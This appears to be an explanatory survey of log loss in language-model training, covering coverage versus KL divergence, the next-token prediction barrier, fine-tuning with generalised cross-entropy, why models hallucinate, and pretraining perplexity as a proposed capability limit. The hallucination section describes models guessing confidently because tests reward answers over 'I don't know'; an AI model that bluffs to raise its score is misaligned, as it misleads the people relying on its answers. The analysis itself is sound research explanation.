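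Chen and colleagues also trained models on a synthetic graph-reasoning task, where they could compare the predictions with the true distribution. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse, and models with a lower KL divergence could do worse at best-of-N sampling. The two measures predicted success about equally well for small N, but coverage was the better predictor for large N. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, while coverage didn't change. These results come from one artificial task, but they fit several earlier studies the paper cites, in which a better next-token predictor wasn't always a better starting point for further training.

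Developers can't measure coverage directly on ordinary text because they don't know the true probabilities. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact maximum of the likelihood. Developers instead usually train language models with about one pass of stochastic gradient descent over the text, updating the parameters after each small batch. Chen and colleagues show that the uncovered share can then grow in proportion to H. Dividing each update by roughly the size of its gradient removes this dependence in the models they analyse.

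### When no model in the family is right

If the family is misspecified, the uncovered share may depend on the smallest KL divergence that any member achieves, and over long responses that can be large. Log loss can also lead to a model that writes badly when a better one is available. Suppose a developer has two models and every response has 4,000 tokens. Model A is perfect on 99.9% of prompts but loses 1 nat per token on the rest. Model B has a 0.075% chance, at every token, of writing something that never occurs in real text, and is otherwise perfect:

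| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess log loss per response | 4.0 nats | 3.0 nats |
| Responses without an error | at least 99.9% | 5% |
| Prompts with an error-free response in 100 attempts | at least 99.9% | 99.4% |

Model B has the lower log loss, although 95% of its responses contain an error. The difference would be noticeable to someone who reads only one response, but hardly to someone who can check 100.

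*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how far better training could avoid this. It compares models by the squared Hellinger distance, which adds up (√η − √q)² over all possible responses. If the unsquared distance is D, the model's responses are on average at most D worse than real ones on any quality scale from 0 to 1. In a well-specified family with M members, the model fitted by maximum likelihood has a squared distance of at most 2 ln(M/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ, whatever the length of the responses.

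If the family is misspecified, training on log loss can produce a model whose squared distance is larger than the best member's by a factor proportional to H. Suppose the best member has a squared distance of 0.0001, so its responses are at most 0.01 worse than real ones. Ignoring constants, a factor of 4,000 would raise the squared distance to 0.4, and the trained model's responses could be up to 0.63 worse than real ones. The result can be even worse if some members give real responses probabilities close to zero.

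Changing the loss on each token doesn't solve the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for every method that minimises a sum of token losses, the factor grows at least in proportion to H in the worst case. The ρ-estimator achieves a constant factor, so the data contain enough information, but it is impractical to compute. Even for models with fixed features, no fast algorithm can keep the factor from growing roughly like a power of H if a standard assumption in cryptography holds.

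The barrier is therefore a weakness of next-token prediction in general, and gives no reason to replace log loss with another token loss. Rohatgi and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Dylan Foster and others that, even in well-specified families, the guarantees for squared error and zero-one loss worsen with length in a way that those for log loss do not. The barrier probably matters most for small models trained to imitate larger ones, since they may be unable to represent what the larger models do.

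### Fine-tuning with other losses

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already makes good predictions on many subjects. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, asked whether log loss is still the right choice at that point. They replaced the log loss of each token with

(1 − p^α)/α

where p is the probability the model gave to the training token. This is the formula for generalised cross-entropy, with log loss as the limit when α approaches 0. At α = 1 it is 1 − p, which they write as −p because the constant has no effect. The slope with respect to the token's score has size p^α(1 − p), which is largest at p = α/(α + 1). Log loss therefore gives the most weight to tokens the model found almost impossible, −p to those with a probability of one half, and α = 10 to those with about 91%.

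They fine-tuned models of several sizes on subjects that the models knew well, partly or hardly at all. Before fine-tuning, the average probability of the training tokens was about 0.8 in mathematics, between 0.5 and 0.6 in medicine, and at most 0.07 in puzzles that spell out words in large letters made of keyboard characters. A selection of the results follows, as average scores in percent:

| Subject and model | Before fine-tuning | Log loss | −p |
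|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.56 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 63.6 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Seven languages with little training text, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 16.2 | 13.3 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 35.20 | 0 |

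Li and colleagues consider the medical results a tie. On the puzzles, −p failed completely because its slope is close to zero when p is close to zero, so the model learned almost nothing from the correct answers. When models were trained on general instructions, −p did better as model size increased. An automatic judge preferred the −p model's answers to the log-loss model's 41% of the time with 3 billion parameters, 50% with 7 billion and 57% with 14 billion.

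The problem in mathematics came from the tokens with the lowest probabilities. When tokens with probabilities below 0.2 were left out of training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.16% with log loss, slightly better than with −p. On a smaller model, training on only the 10% of tokens with the highest probabilities worked better than ordinary fine-tuning. A model can learn few new facts from tokens it already predicts well, so much of the improvement probably came from making its existing predictions more confident.

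The scoring method may have exaggerated the advantage of −p in mathematics, where Li and colleagues sampled answers from the model's own probabilities (a temperature of 1) and averaged over 16 attempts. If a solution has 100 steps and the model gives the right token a probability of 99% at each, sampling gets every step right only 37% of the time, while always taking the most probable token gets them all right. Minimising −p pushes probability towards the most common token, so it would help under sampling even if it never changed which token was most probable. In medicine and on the puzzles, Li and colleagues always took the most probable token, and −p had no clear advantage. Scoring the mathematics models the same way would show how much of the difference remains.

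Li and colleagues explain their results by saying that the classical arguments for log loss assume training from scratch on simple tasks. This is only partly right. The propriety of log loss and its Bayes consistency concern the predictions that minimise the expected loss, and these are the same wherever training starts. But fine-tuning does violate other assumptions:

- The training tokens are not draws from the probabilities the user wants. A worked solution is one of many good ones, and a user who checks only the final answer doesn't care about its wording.
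- Training stops after one pass, usually far from the minimum, so the starting point still affects the result.
- The data are not ample. The mathematics models had billions of parameters and trained on 67,000 solutions.

A theorem in the paper supports the pattern in the results but isn't conclusive. It compares how fast each loss improves the model at the first instant of training, under strong simplifications. It measures improvement by the average probability of the correct token, which is what training with the loss −p maximises when the labels are right.

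Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on multiple-choice science questions. With correct labels, a model with 14 billion parameters answered 95.0% correctly after training on log loss and 93.4% after training on −p. With what they describe as small amounts of label noise, accuracy fell to 27.0% with log loss and 91.6% with −p. This shows that −p can be far more robust, but the size of the drop with log loss is puzzling. If a small share of the labels is wrong at random, the right answer is still the most probable one, and a model has little chance to memorise errors in a single pass.

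The prediction that minimises the expected value of −p puts all its probability on the most common token. A correct solution that begins with a less common token would then have zero probability, so the model would never sample it, however many attempts it made. Average accuracy doesn't measure this problem. Developers who plan to use best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning afterwards therefore have a reason to keep log loss, or at least to check coverage before switching.

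### Why accurate probabilities can produce false statements

A model with the lowest possible log loss can still generate many false statements. If a certain person's birthday is not in the training data, the best prediction is a probability of about 1/365 for each date, and a program that samples a date from these probabilities will be wrong 99.7% of the time.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a theorem by comparing writing with classification. Suppose there are V valid responses and E false ones, and the training text contains only valid ones. Consider a test in which half the items come from real text and half are false responses chosen at random, and use the model as a classifier that accepts an item if its probability is above 1/E. Then

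rate of false responses ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − V/E − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted items and their true total probability. Log loss matters because of δ. If the two totals differ, rescaling the probabilities of all accepted items lowers the expected log loss, so a well-trained model should have a δ near zero. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones must then write false ones.

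For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the theorem gives a rough lower bound on the error rate. The share of facts that never appear in the training text is roughly the share that appear exactly once, by an estimate due to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

Squared error would lead to the same false birthdays as log loss because both have the same best prediction, so the theorem is not a case against log loss in particular. Kalai and colleagues point out that false statements are not inevitable, because a system can answer "I don't know" when its probabilities are too spread out. Accurate probabilities make that easier, and most models are well calibrated over the meanings of short answers after pretraining, though often less so after further training. The theorem's division of responses into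 valid and false leaves out answers that are partly right or misleading.

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep making false statements after further training mostly because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1/365 chance of being right raises the expected score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t = 0.9, an error loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Developers might not adopt this, since users may prefer a chatbot that always answers.

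### Pretraining loss as a measure of progress

Log loss has recently also been used to measure how capable language models are becoming. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token. A loss of 0.69 nats, for example, is a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. He argues from information theory that a language model's abilities come mostly from training a better compressor. He suggests that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

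OpenAI also published its models' losses on private source code that they had not trained on. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses are in nats, the fall of 0.15 per token from GPT-4 to the last model multiplies the probability of a 100-token passage by more than three million.

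In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses in OpenAI's record, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The reason may be specific to OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all the research accumulated in that time at once.

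Broader indexes of capability didn't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Pretraining loss measures one prediction at a time, so it would not capture such differences. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss had earlier hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though the models became more capable. It attributes OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to reasoning and post-training.

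Per-token losses are hard to compare across companies because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.80 nats, and another splits it into 800 tokens with an average of 0.95. The second model has a higher loss per token but a lower total, 760 nats against 800, so it predicts the file better. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the file would remove this problem, but the result would still depend on which text the companies chose. Nobody knows the entropy of that text, so the loss doesn't show how much the model could still improve.

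In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things.

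Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. Among reasoning models with public parameters, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on pretraining loss could slow progress by about half at most.
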